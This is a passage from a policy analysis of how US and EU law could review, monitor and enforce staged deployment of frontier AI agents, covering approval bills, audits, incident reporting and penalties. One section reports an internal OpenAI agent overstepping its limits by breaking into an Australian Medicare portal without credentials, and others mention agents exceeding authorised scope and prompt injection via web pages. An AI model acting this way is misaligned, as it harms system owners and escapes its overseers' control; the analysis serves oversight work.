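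A judge would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the companies would hold most of the evidence the government needs. The draft partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The threshold would still be hard to meet before a release. A filter that catches 94% of harmful requests instead of 98% is a good reason to delay stage 2, but by itself it does not show that 50 people are likely to be hurt soon. Khan describes Anthropic's June framework as a regime like the one for aviation safety, in which the government could block deployments that fail testing. The draft bill appears narrower, since a failed test would matter only if it revealed a near-term catastrophe.

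The FRONTIER Act would let an agency restrict a model without asking a court first. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that sponsors introduced the bill on July 23 and that it would require incident reports and reviews by independent verification organisations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers internal use, the Secretary could intervene in stage 0 of the example release, before any customer had the agent.

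Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the power covers systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but Crowell & Moring describe it as applying when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. On the law firm's reading, the Secretary could respond to a disaster but not prevent a risky launch.

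ARI's proposal combines an agency's speed with a court's review. A senior official could immediately halt development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did ask, the order would stay in force until the court ruled or a fixed period ended. To extend the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects the government to use this power rarely, because developers would also have to write their own stopping conditions into their safety frameworks. If a developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would pause until they resolved the disagreement. In the example release, that rule would probably do more than the emergency power to delay stage 2.

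Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were also negotiating a bill in September. It would let the government block the release of some models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government.

### The American AI Security Act

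Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. It comes closer to Apollo's recommendation than the other proposals do, because it would require developers to give the government information about their deployment plans.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the procedure. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying it after a substantial modification, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which the government could extend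 once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

This is approval with a time limit. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer says the government should test new models and say "This is OK" or "Make these changes" before release. He argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The NSA has cleared staff who understand hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would have an interest in using a model that finds new weaknesses in common software, as well as in reviewing it. The regulations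 would need to limit what the NSA may do with a model it receives for review.

The deployment plan would make the NSA's review more useful. The NSA could learn that the example developer's agent is good at hacking by testing it. But it would need the plan to learn that 40 organisations will get the agent first, that some may be exempt from the filter, and that nobody has decided whether the organisations can fine-tune the agent or connect it to the internet. The NSA could then recommend forbidding fine-tuning and internet access during stage 1, which would not require changing the model.

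A single review before stage 1 would come too early for some of the evidence. The NSA would see the developer's claim that the filter catches 98% of harmful requests, but the auditor doesn't find the true figure of about 94% until stage 1 is under way. Moving from 40 organisations to paying customers does not modify the model, so it might not trigger a second review. The NSA could make its recommendations conditional, for example by recommending that stage 2 wait until an outside auditor has confirmed the 98% figure. If deployment depends on following the recommendations, the government could then enforce a stage condition that the developer wrote for itself.

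The review also concentrates on a model's capabilities and may miss how it tends to behave. If a model like GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorised scope but was no better at hacking than one already on sale, the NSA might have no reason to object. Its reviewers would need instructions to test behaviour as well. If a deployment plan reported how often an agent exceeded its permissions, they could use that to decide what to test.

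The following table compares the main proposals:

| Effect of a bad finding | Proposal | Who acts | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public learns of it | OpenAI's blueprint | Developer publishes CAISI's findings and its response | Developer may release |
| Private consultation | Executive order of June 2026 | Developer and government, if the developer takes part | Developer may release |
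| Court may halt release | Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce asks a federal judge | Developer may release |
| Agency may halt release | FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Developer may release |
| Agency may halt release, with prompt court review | ARI's blueprint | Senior official, then a court | Developer may release; an existing order lapses after 72 hours |
| Release waits for review | American AI Security Act | NSA | Developer may release after the deadline |

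Some proposals go further than approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring also report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to bar models that can improve themselves without human help until the government has safeguards in place. An earlier Senate bill from December 2024, now defunct, would have created a federal review office and prohibited the deployment of risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

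Any bill that the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Trump can still veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict.

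### Reasons to make developers wait

Khan accepts that publishing findings and holding companies liable would be enough for most of OpenAI's blueprint, but not for the worst risks, because a lawsuit after a biological attack cannot undo the harm. The power to halt a deployment helps only if it is used before such harm occurs.

This argument is stronger for some steps than for others. If the example developer gives its agent to 40 vetted organisations and can cut them off within minutes, an agency with the power to halt deployment could correct most mistakes in time. It could correct fewer at stage 3, when the agent runs 10 million sessions a day. If the developer wanted to publish the weights, the agency would have to decide beforehand, because it could not undo the publication.

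Developers also know far more about their models than regulators do. If a regulator only has the power to halt a release, developers have little reason to share what they know, because a regulator that knows less is less able to justify an order. Requiring approval reverses this incentive, because a developer cannot sell its model until it has convinced the reviewer. Carpenter and Ezell add in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would collect for its own decision, so companies test more. Companies that will need approval for later products also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

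A common rule would also help cautious developers, because a company that delays a model on its own loses customers to rivals that don't. If every company has to wait for the same review, each loses less business by being cautious.

### The comparison with drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of an agency that must approve a product before a company can sell it. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires testing and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to test properly, and without the tests the regulator would have little basis for a veto.

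They list the conditions that make this work for medicines, and examine how far frontier AI meets them:

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | Usually a particular molecule | A model that developers and customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | Sponsors submit a file on each drug | A few large developers, though cheaper training could add many small ones |
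| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, with established statistics | Some harms that nobody has foreseen |
| Visible testing | The regulator observes trials on roughly the same schedule as the company | Developers can test in private, and their records vary |
| Visible development | Insurers and licensed doctors make unapproved sales hard to hide | Large training runs need detectable data centres; small modifications do not |

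The comparison with the FDA holds best for the companies being regulated. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, far fewer than the drug companies the FDA supervises. Each spends so much on computing that it would struggle to hide a large new model from a regulator looking for one.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that later modifications make it difficult to decide when a model counts as new, so it is unclear what the agency would be approving. A deployment plan partly solves this problem. If the plan identifies the version, settings, tools and users, the agency can limit its approval to that combination.

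The comparison with drug approval is weakest on measuring risk. Drug regulators know where to look for most side effects and can study thousands of similar patients. Unlike a drug's side effects, misuse of an AI agent can suddenly become more common when somebody shares a new jailbreak. Regulators may also fail to test the scenario that matters. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which underestimated the effect of falling house prices.

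Another difference is that an AI model can cause harm before release, because thieves can steal it and its developer can use it internally. A drug that fails its trials can stay in storage without hurting anyone. Requiring approval at the point of sale would therefore do little about the dangers of stage 0. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

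Drug approval also shows that companies may not keep their commitments once they have permission to sell. The FDA approved some drugs in 2008 on the understanding that companies would carry out further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research that found only 26 of 85 such commitments fulfilled five years later. An AI regulator should therefore ask for important evidence before each new stage, while the developer still needs its permission.

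Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI, and some of their objections are weaker than they were in 2024. Government bodies now have experience testing frontier models, and several laws require developers to document their risks. But reviewers still cannot estimate the risk of a new AI agent as well as that of a new painkiller, and they should not present an approval as if they could.

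### Capture, thin expertise and unsettled standards

Companies have an incentive to influence a regulator that can block a product worth billions of dollars. Khan worries mainly about who designs the tests, and less about bribery or friendship. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its methods with developers, using measurements they supply. The tests could then favor the companies being tested, even if the law itself is neutral. Khan wants the methods published and independently validated, with the agency keeping the final say over them.

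Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition, since they can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than newcomers. A high threshold reduces this problem. ARI's blueprint would cover only developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. But a startup would still face the full cost of compliance just as it reached the frontier.

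Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. An agency that hires these people gains expertise, but it also risks conflicts of interest as staff move between the agency and the companies it reviews. Cooling-off periods would help, though strict ones would make it even harder to recruit people who could earn more in industry. Mistakes by inexperienced reviewers matter more under approval than under disclosure, because a developer can publish a reply to a flawed report but can't sell a model that the agency has wrongly refused.

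Setting standards is harder than finding staff. According to Khan, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself, and OpenAI's blueprint never defines the "severe risk" that several of its duties depend on. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the government still had not decided which incidents companies must report. Without a standard, an agency responsible for approving models might refuse them on instinct, or approve them all because it could not justify a refusal.

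The FDA began without finished standards, and Carpenter and Ezell describe its requirements developing alongside the science of drug trials. An AI regulator could likewise start with what it can already check, such as the filter and the rollback, and give written reasons for its judgement on the rest. Abolishing state laws before building the federal reviewer would be riskier. Khan warns that companies might then spend years under no working rules.

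### How long companies and customers would wait

The harm from delaying a release depends on how quickly models go out of date. The longest review under the American AI Security Act would take 60 days. The research group Epoch AI compares models across many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. If a model typically leads that index for seven weeks, the best model in the world at the start of a 60-day review would typically lose its lead 11 days before it went on sale.

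This exaggerates the commercial damage if every developer has to wait. Rivals' models would also arrive 60 days late, so each leader would still have about seven weeks at the top. The delay would not grow from one model to the next as long as developers kept working during the reviews. But customers would always be about two months behind, and developers would lose ground to foreign competitors the rules did not cover. The delay would also do some harm to safety, because security teams would wait longer for tools that find weaknesses in their own systems.

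If the law did not treat internal use as a release, the example developer could avoid much of the wait by submitting its plan at the start of stage 0. The NSA could then examine the agent while the developer's 500 staff were using it. If the developer instead finished stage 0 before applying, the ten weeks from its first outside customer to general availability would start only after the review. With a 60-day review, general availability would come almost 19 weeks after the application.

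A review can also delay a repair. If retraining the faulty filter counted as a substantial modification, customers might be left with the old filter for 60 days while the NSA examined the new one. The regulations should allow urgent repairs and have the reviewers check them afterwards, as in the auditor's review.

### How many reviewers an agency would need

No agency publishes figures for this work, so the following calculation rests on assumptions. Suppose developers submit 25 models a year, each review takes six people six weeks, and each reviewer works 45 weeks a year:

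25 × 6 × 6 = 900 person-weeks

900 ÷ 45 = 20 full-time reviewers

Twenty specialists would be hard but not impossible to find. If each cost $500,000 a year, also an assumption, together they would cost $10 million a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan expects a shortage of experts and secure computing facilities. Banking needs far more people, with over 60,000 examiners at government agencies in 2022 by Carpenter and Ezell's count, but it also has thousands of firms.

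The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each of the three outside stages in the example release needed its own full review, and other developers released models the same way, the agency would need 60 reviewers to do 75 reviews a year. Lighter checks at later stages would require fewer reviewers, since the reviewers would already know the model.

Even at 25 reviews, each review would take six weeks, so it would miss the initial 30-day deadline and need the extension. To finish in 30 days, the agency would need about nine people on each review instead of six. That assumes the work can be divided, but extra staff can't shorten a test that has to run for several days.

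Developers also won't space their submissions evenly. Twenty people can form only three teams of six. If submissions arrive at random, more than three reviews will be in progress about a third of the time, so the agency would be short of reviewers even with nobody on leave. With five teams, it would be short only about 7% of the time, but it would need a staff of about 35 to keep 30 at work. The peaks might be worse than this, because companies often respond to a rival's launch with one of their own.

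ARI thinks the government can maintain enough expertise to examine developers, but probably not enough capacity to examine all of them continuously. It would later let accredited private reviewers take over some compliance checks, while the government continued to judge whether safeguards are adequate. In an approval regime, this would mean that private auditors rerun tests and government staff decide what the results mean for the release.

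### When the reviewers miss the deadline

Under both OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act, the developer may release a model if the government takes too long to review it. This makes sense because without a deadline, an agency could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review, and would never have to defend its decision in court.

But an unfinished review is no evidence that a model is safe. Khan objects that OpenAI's rule would be weakest when the agency was busiest. The rule could also reward developers for sending documents late or submitting a model when they knew the reviewers were overloaded. Starting the clock only when the agency has the full plan and working access to the model would remove part of that advantage. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. The American AI Security Act includes an extension, but the developer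 can still release the model when the extension ends.

The consequence of a missed deadline should depend on whether the developer can reverse the next step. If the NSA ran out of time before stage 1 of the example release, the developer could admit the 40 organisations while the review continued, provided it had shown that it could cut off their access. The missed deadline should not allow it to skip ahead to a public release. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should have to wait for a decision, but it should have the right to ask a court to order the agency to decide by a fixed date.

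## Checking that the deployment keeps to the plan

Reviewers approve a plan for one model with particular tools and users. After launch, the developer can change any of these in minutes. Suppose that in the example release the repaired filter passes its retest and stage 2 opens. On day 16, the developer turns on open web access for paying customers, which the plan excluded. An auditor or regulator might learn of this from the company's records, a test, an incident report or an employee.

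Brundage and colleagues want auditors to periodically examine in depth what changes slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and to review major events, such as releases and serious incidents, as they happen. They want software to continuously monitor what changes fastest, including the system's settings and its behaviour when customers' programs call it.

### The change register and the version in service

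A change register is a dated list of every change to the model, its tools and the people who can use it. Each entry should name the person who approved the change, the customers it affects and the relevant part of the plan. An auditor who reads the register regularly can spot a gradual departure from the plan, such as ten small increases in the number of accounts.

Staff may leave changes out of the register, for example because they think of web access as a product feature rather than a change to the model. A company could also comply in name only by writing "performance improvements" beside every change, or by filling in the register the night before the auditor visits. This is harder if the software that sends changes to customers writes the entries itself and blocks any change without one.

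To find unrecorded changes, the auditor needs to know what the servers are running. Each server can regularly compute a hash of the files it is using, and the auditor can compare it with the approved hash. The hash should cover the system prompt, filter, tool permissions and network rules as well as the weights, because a change such as turning on a browser doesn't alter the weights. It can still miss settings that apply to a single customer. A dishonest company could send the hash of the approved files instead of the ones in use, so the auditor should pick servers at random and be present when they compute the hash.

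### Retests through customer accounts

An auditor with an ordinary customer account can test the product without relying on the company's records. Testing for open web access takes little work. The auditor puts a random code on a new website and asks the agent to open the page and report the code. If the agent reports the correct code, it has reached a site that nobody had approved. Retesting the filter takes more work, because the auditor needs new harmful requests each time.

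The delay depends on how often the auditor tests. If the auditor tests the example agent on the first day of stage 2 and every four weeks after that, the second test falls on the day the agent becomes available to everybody. Weekly tests would find the web access on day 22. A program could run the web test every day and the filter test once a month.

Retests miss functions available only to other customers. A developer that recognises the auditor's account can also give it the approved settings while everyone else gets different ones. Accounts under other names would help, but the developer checks its customers' identities, and an auditor should not have to forge documents to pass. A few real customers could run the test for the auditor instead.

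### Log samples and customers' privacy

Logs show what customers and the agent did. If 1% of sessions use open web access, a random sample of 300 sessions has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 0.1% do, the chance is only 26%. A company could keep a promise to "review log samples" while picking well-behaved customers, or while logging the agent's answers but not its tool use. The auditor should therefore draw the sample from a complete list of sessions.

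Customers have good reasons to keep their sessions private. If a security firm uses the agent to examine a hospital's network, the log may list the hospital's weaknesses, and anyone who reads it could leak them. Some business customers insist on zero data retention, under which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. An auditor can't sample those sessions later, so somebody planning an attack would prefer such an account.

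Deleting data quickly also makes incidents harder to investigate. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission believes early signs of a serious incident can easily be lost or overwritten before the company knows anything has happened, and it wants companies to document such information continuously.

Developers can do some of this checking without reading what customers write. They can record the time of each session, the model version, the tools the agent used and the websites it contacted, and delete everything else. In the example release, these records would reveal the web access as soon as anyone used it, but not whether the agent visited a website to read it or to attack it. An automated monitor can look for attacks during the session and save only the result, but if researchers discover a new jailbreak a month later, nobody can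 check who had already used it.

The developer could also delete ordinary sessions immediately, keep flagged ones for a fixed time, and let only a few reviewers read them. Some processors can produce a signed record of the software they ran. An auditor could use this record to confirm that the filter was running during a customer's sessions, without seeing the sessions.

For an agent with dangerous hacking ability, the developer should keep records of which tools and websites the agent uses for every customer, and offer zero content retention only to organisations it has vetted. Even these limited records reveal something about a customer's work, so the contract should mention them. The plan should also state what share of sessions the auditor can sample and whether any customers are exempt, because checking 1% of sessions means less if the largest customers are left out.

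### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but usually only after something has gone wrong. The table compares the rules in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* and the EU Code. The New York and Illinois acts take effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
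|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines that an incident occurred, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When it has facts supporting a reasonable belief | When it becomes aware of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | As in California | As in California | Timeline, harm, people affected, model's role, root cause, corrections |
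| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office |

All three states also require developers to report an incident to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But their shared definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so the developer would probably not have to report it if the example agent used its new web access to steal one company's customer records. New York's act covered more kinds of incident before its 2026 amendment, including unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of technical or administrative controls, according to National Law Review.

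The EU Code covers more kinds of harm. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a way to report them.

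A company can delay a report by being slow to decide that anything happened. Mondaq points out that California's law does not define "discover", so a developer might claim that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois leaves less room for that claim. Under the EU Code, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The state rules also require only "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so a company could comply with a few uninformative lines.

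California's quarterly summaries on internal use could reveal smaller problems, such as an agent that keeps leaving its permitted area during stage 0, but only if the developer assesses them as catastrophic risks. The state must restrict access to the summaries to officials with a specific need to know. Its annual public reports, which begin in 2027, will contain anonymised information about critical safety incidents but need not cover the summaries.

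### Staff disclosures

The engineer who turns on a model's web access knows about it before any auditor does. Staff can also reveal things that no log contains, such as a manager's instruction to leave a change out of the register. But they can only report a departure from the plan if they know what the plan allows.

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone a report accuses.

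The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. A covered employee who reported the web access might not be protected either, because breaking a deployment plan does not by itself violate SB 53. But large developers must follow their published frameworks, so the employee would be better protected if the framework committed the company to following its deployment plans.

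National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that covered employees can sue over retaliation. If they show that their disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Illinois has similar reporting channels and also bans retaliation. Its act creates no right to sue, but the state's existing whistleblower law still applies.

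New York's amended act, unlike California's, has no whistleblower section. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also lists this difference. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

A company could meet much of the duty in California or Illinois by putting up a poster and setting up a reporting inbox, even if nobody trusts the inbox. An overseer could ask how many reports arrived and what the company changed because of them. A year without reports might mean that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to report problems.

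### The Medicare portal breach

On June 18, 2026, early on June 19 in Australia, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without an account or password, and read parts of internal program files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

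OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 84 days after the breach by the American date. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

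About 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 before it told Australia. Rules requiring faster reporting could have shortened only the second period. If the rules had applied and the recipient of the report had told Australia the same day, a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have shortened it by 26 days, the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches by 24 days, and California's 15-day deadline by 14 days.

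None of these rules clearly required a report that would reach Australia. The breach caused no known death, injury or catastrophic loss, so it probably fell outside the American definitions. It might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, but OpenAI would report that to the AI Office. California's quarterly summary would have been little help even if OpenAI had assessed the breach as a catastrophic risk. If the company files at the end of each calendar quarter, the summary was due on September 30, almost three weeks after the email. A rule that developers must promptly tell the owner of any system their model enters without permission would fit this case better.

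Automated log checks could have done the most to shorten the first 55 days. OpenAI found the evidence in its own records in August. A random sample would have been almost useless, because even a million sessions drawn from a billion would have only a 0.1% chance of including any particular one. Software that screened every session for signs of a break-in might have raised an alert the same day, though it would also have to keep false alarms to a number staff could handle.

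The other checks would have helped less. A change register might have shown that an agent without the usual safeguards could reach the internet, which might have led someone to watch it more closely. Retests through customer accounts would have tested a different system, because the agent was internal. Staff could have told an authority in August, but only after the security team had found the breach, and California's special protection might not have covered them.

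OpenAI also sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The notification took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A deployment plan could reduce such delays by listing emergency contacts at the main governments whose systems an agent might reach, and by requiring a phone call as well as an email.

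### Open web access in the example release

For the example release, the timing depends on how the developer and auditor have set up each check:

| Check | When it reveals the web access |
|---|---|
| Change register | Day 16 if software writes the entries; perhaps never if staff do |
| Record of the version in service | Day 16 if it covers tools and network rules; never if it covers only the weights |
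| Retest through a customer account | Day 16 or 17 with daily tests; day 22 with weekly tests; day 29 with four-weekly tests |
| Log sample | At the next sample, if the logs include websites and enough sessions use them |
| Incident report | After serious harm, if at all |
| Staff disclosure | Any day, or never |

The developer should combine an automatic register with a daily web test, because the test doesn't depend on the company's records. At the 107,000 sessions a day assumed for stage 2, finding the change on day 22 instead of day 29 would prevent about 750,000 sessions with unapproved web access.

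Once the auditor finds the change, the developer should turn off web access, stop deleting logs and check every session since day 16 for attacks. It should do this even if it says that customers wanted the feature and nobody got hurt, because the safety case for the release relied on limits on the agent's tools to show that the agent would not attack anyone on its own. The developer removed one of those limits without revising the safety case.

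The developer could have asked for the change by submitting an amendment before day 16:

| Part | What the amendment should have contained |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent may open public websites but may not log in, send forms or run downloaded programs |
| Users | 100 named customers for the first two weeks |
| New harms | The agent attacks a website; hidden instructions on a web page take control of the agent |
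| Test results | The agent's behaviour with web access, with the filter off and on; the filter's performance against instructions hidden in web pages |
| Safety case | A new argument that the agent will not attack anyone on its own |
| Monitoring | A record of every website contacted, and an alert for any attempted break-in |
| Rollback | A switch that turns off web access separately, with the date of its last rehearsal |
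| Approval | The chief technology officer's written decision, after the auditor has responded |

The limits in the first row would need technical enforcement and testing. A ban on logging in would not have stopped the Medicare agent, which needed no account. The developer would also have to check whether the new function requires an updated filing with the AI Office.

The amendment should also restart the count of clean sessions, because sessions without web access provide little evidence about an agent that has it. The earlier upper bound of 10 serious events a day at stage 3 relied on 3 million clean sessions in stage 2. If the developer leaves web access on from day 16, only the sessions from the last 13 days of stage 2 are relevant, about 1.4 million. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound rises to about 22 events a day. The developer would need at least another two weeks of stage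 2 to return to the original bound.

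## Enforcing the plan

No current law punishes a developer simply for breaking a deployment plan. In the example release, the developer that gave paying customers open web access on day 16 would face a penalty only if the change also broke another duty, such as one under the EU's AI Act or a promise in the safety framework that an American state requires the company to follow. Only the EU has the full range of enforcement powers, from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

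### The EU's powers

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, would normally begin with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the act requires and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For the example release, the AI Office could ask for the change register and the developer's reasons for thinking that web access was safe.

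If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel of independent scientists that advises it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the source code and the servers that run the model, up to everything the provider's own staff can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of its tests, which makes it harder for a dishonest company to recognise the testers and show them a safer version.

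The next step is to ask for a correction. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. On a literal reading, the AI Office could therefore ask the example developer to withdraw its agent sooner than it could ask for a better filter, though a court would probably expect it to try the milder measure first.

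The Commission can also use Article 93 to make a deployment plan binding. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would reduce the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The example developer could offer its stage conditions, and the Commission could reopen the case if the developer later broke them. The Commission cannot write the plan itself under this procedure, but a provider that might otherwise lose access to its market has a good reason to offer one.

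According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the act, failed to answer a request or answered it misleadingly, refused access to a model, or did not carry out a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

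Before the Commission can fine a provider, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings and access to the documents behind them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

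In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and evidence that on its face shows an infringement. This is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop order. A company might challenge such an order in court because the power to issue it appears in a procedural regulation and not in the act's articles on the Commission's powers over models.

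### Penalties in the three American states

California, New York and Illinois rely on fines. Their attorneys general enforce the rules on frontier models, and none of the three acts lets an agency withdraw a model as the Commission can. National Law Review reports maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California and, in Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's amended act uses the same amounts as Illinois. The Illinois emergency management agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

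The laws punish different things:

| Breach | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 | Illinois, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or file a required document | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Making false statements | Yes, in answers to the Commission | Yes, on catastrophic risk or compliance | As in California | As in California |
| Breaking one's own framework | Only if this also breaks the act | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
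| Releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the provider failed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Only if the framework forbade it | Only if the framework forbade it | Only if the framework forbade it |

In the three states, a deployment plan is therefore enforceable only if the framework commits the company to following it. If the example developer's framework made that commitment, opening the web on day 16 would be a violation, though it is less clear how many violations it would count as. If a California court counted each of the 13 remaining days of stage 2 separately, the maximum penalty would be $13 million instead of $1 million.

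The false claim about the filter would be harder to punish, because the auditor found no sign that the developer had misreported its own test. Illinois exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The developer would have a much harder time claiming this exemption if it kept publishing the 98% figure after reading the auditor's report.

### What authorities have done so far

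The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The later date cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know when the requests arrived. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, which *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) places on that weekend.

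The sources also differ on whether companies had to reply. The requests were binding because they went to providers of models, who under Article 91 "shall supply the information requested". The requests had the title "Simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a simple request, but that rule applies to requests about AI systems, meaning finished products, that the AI Office supervises under a different article.

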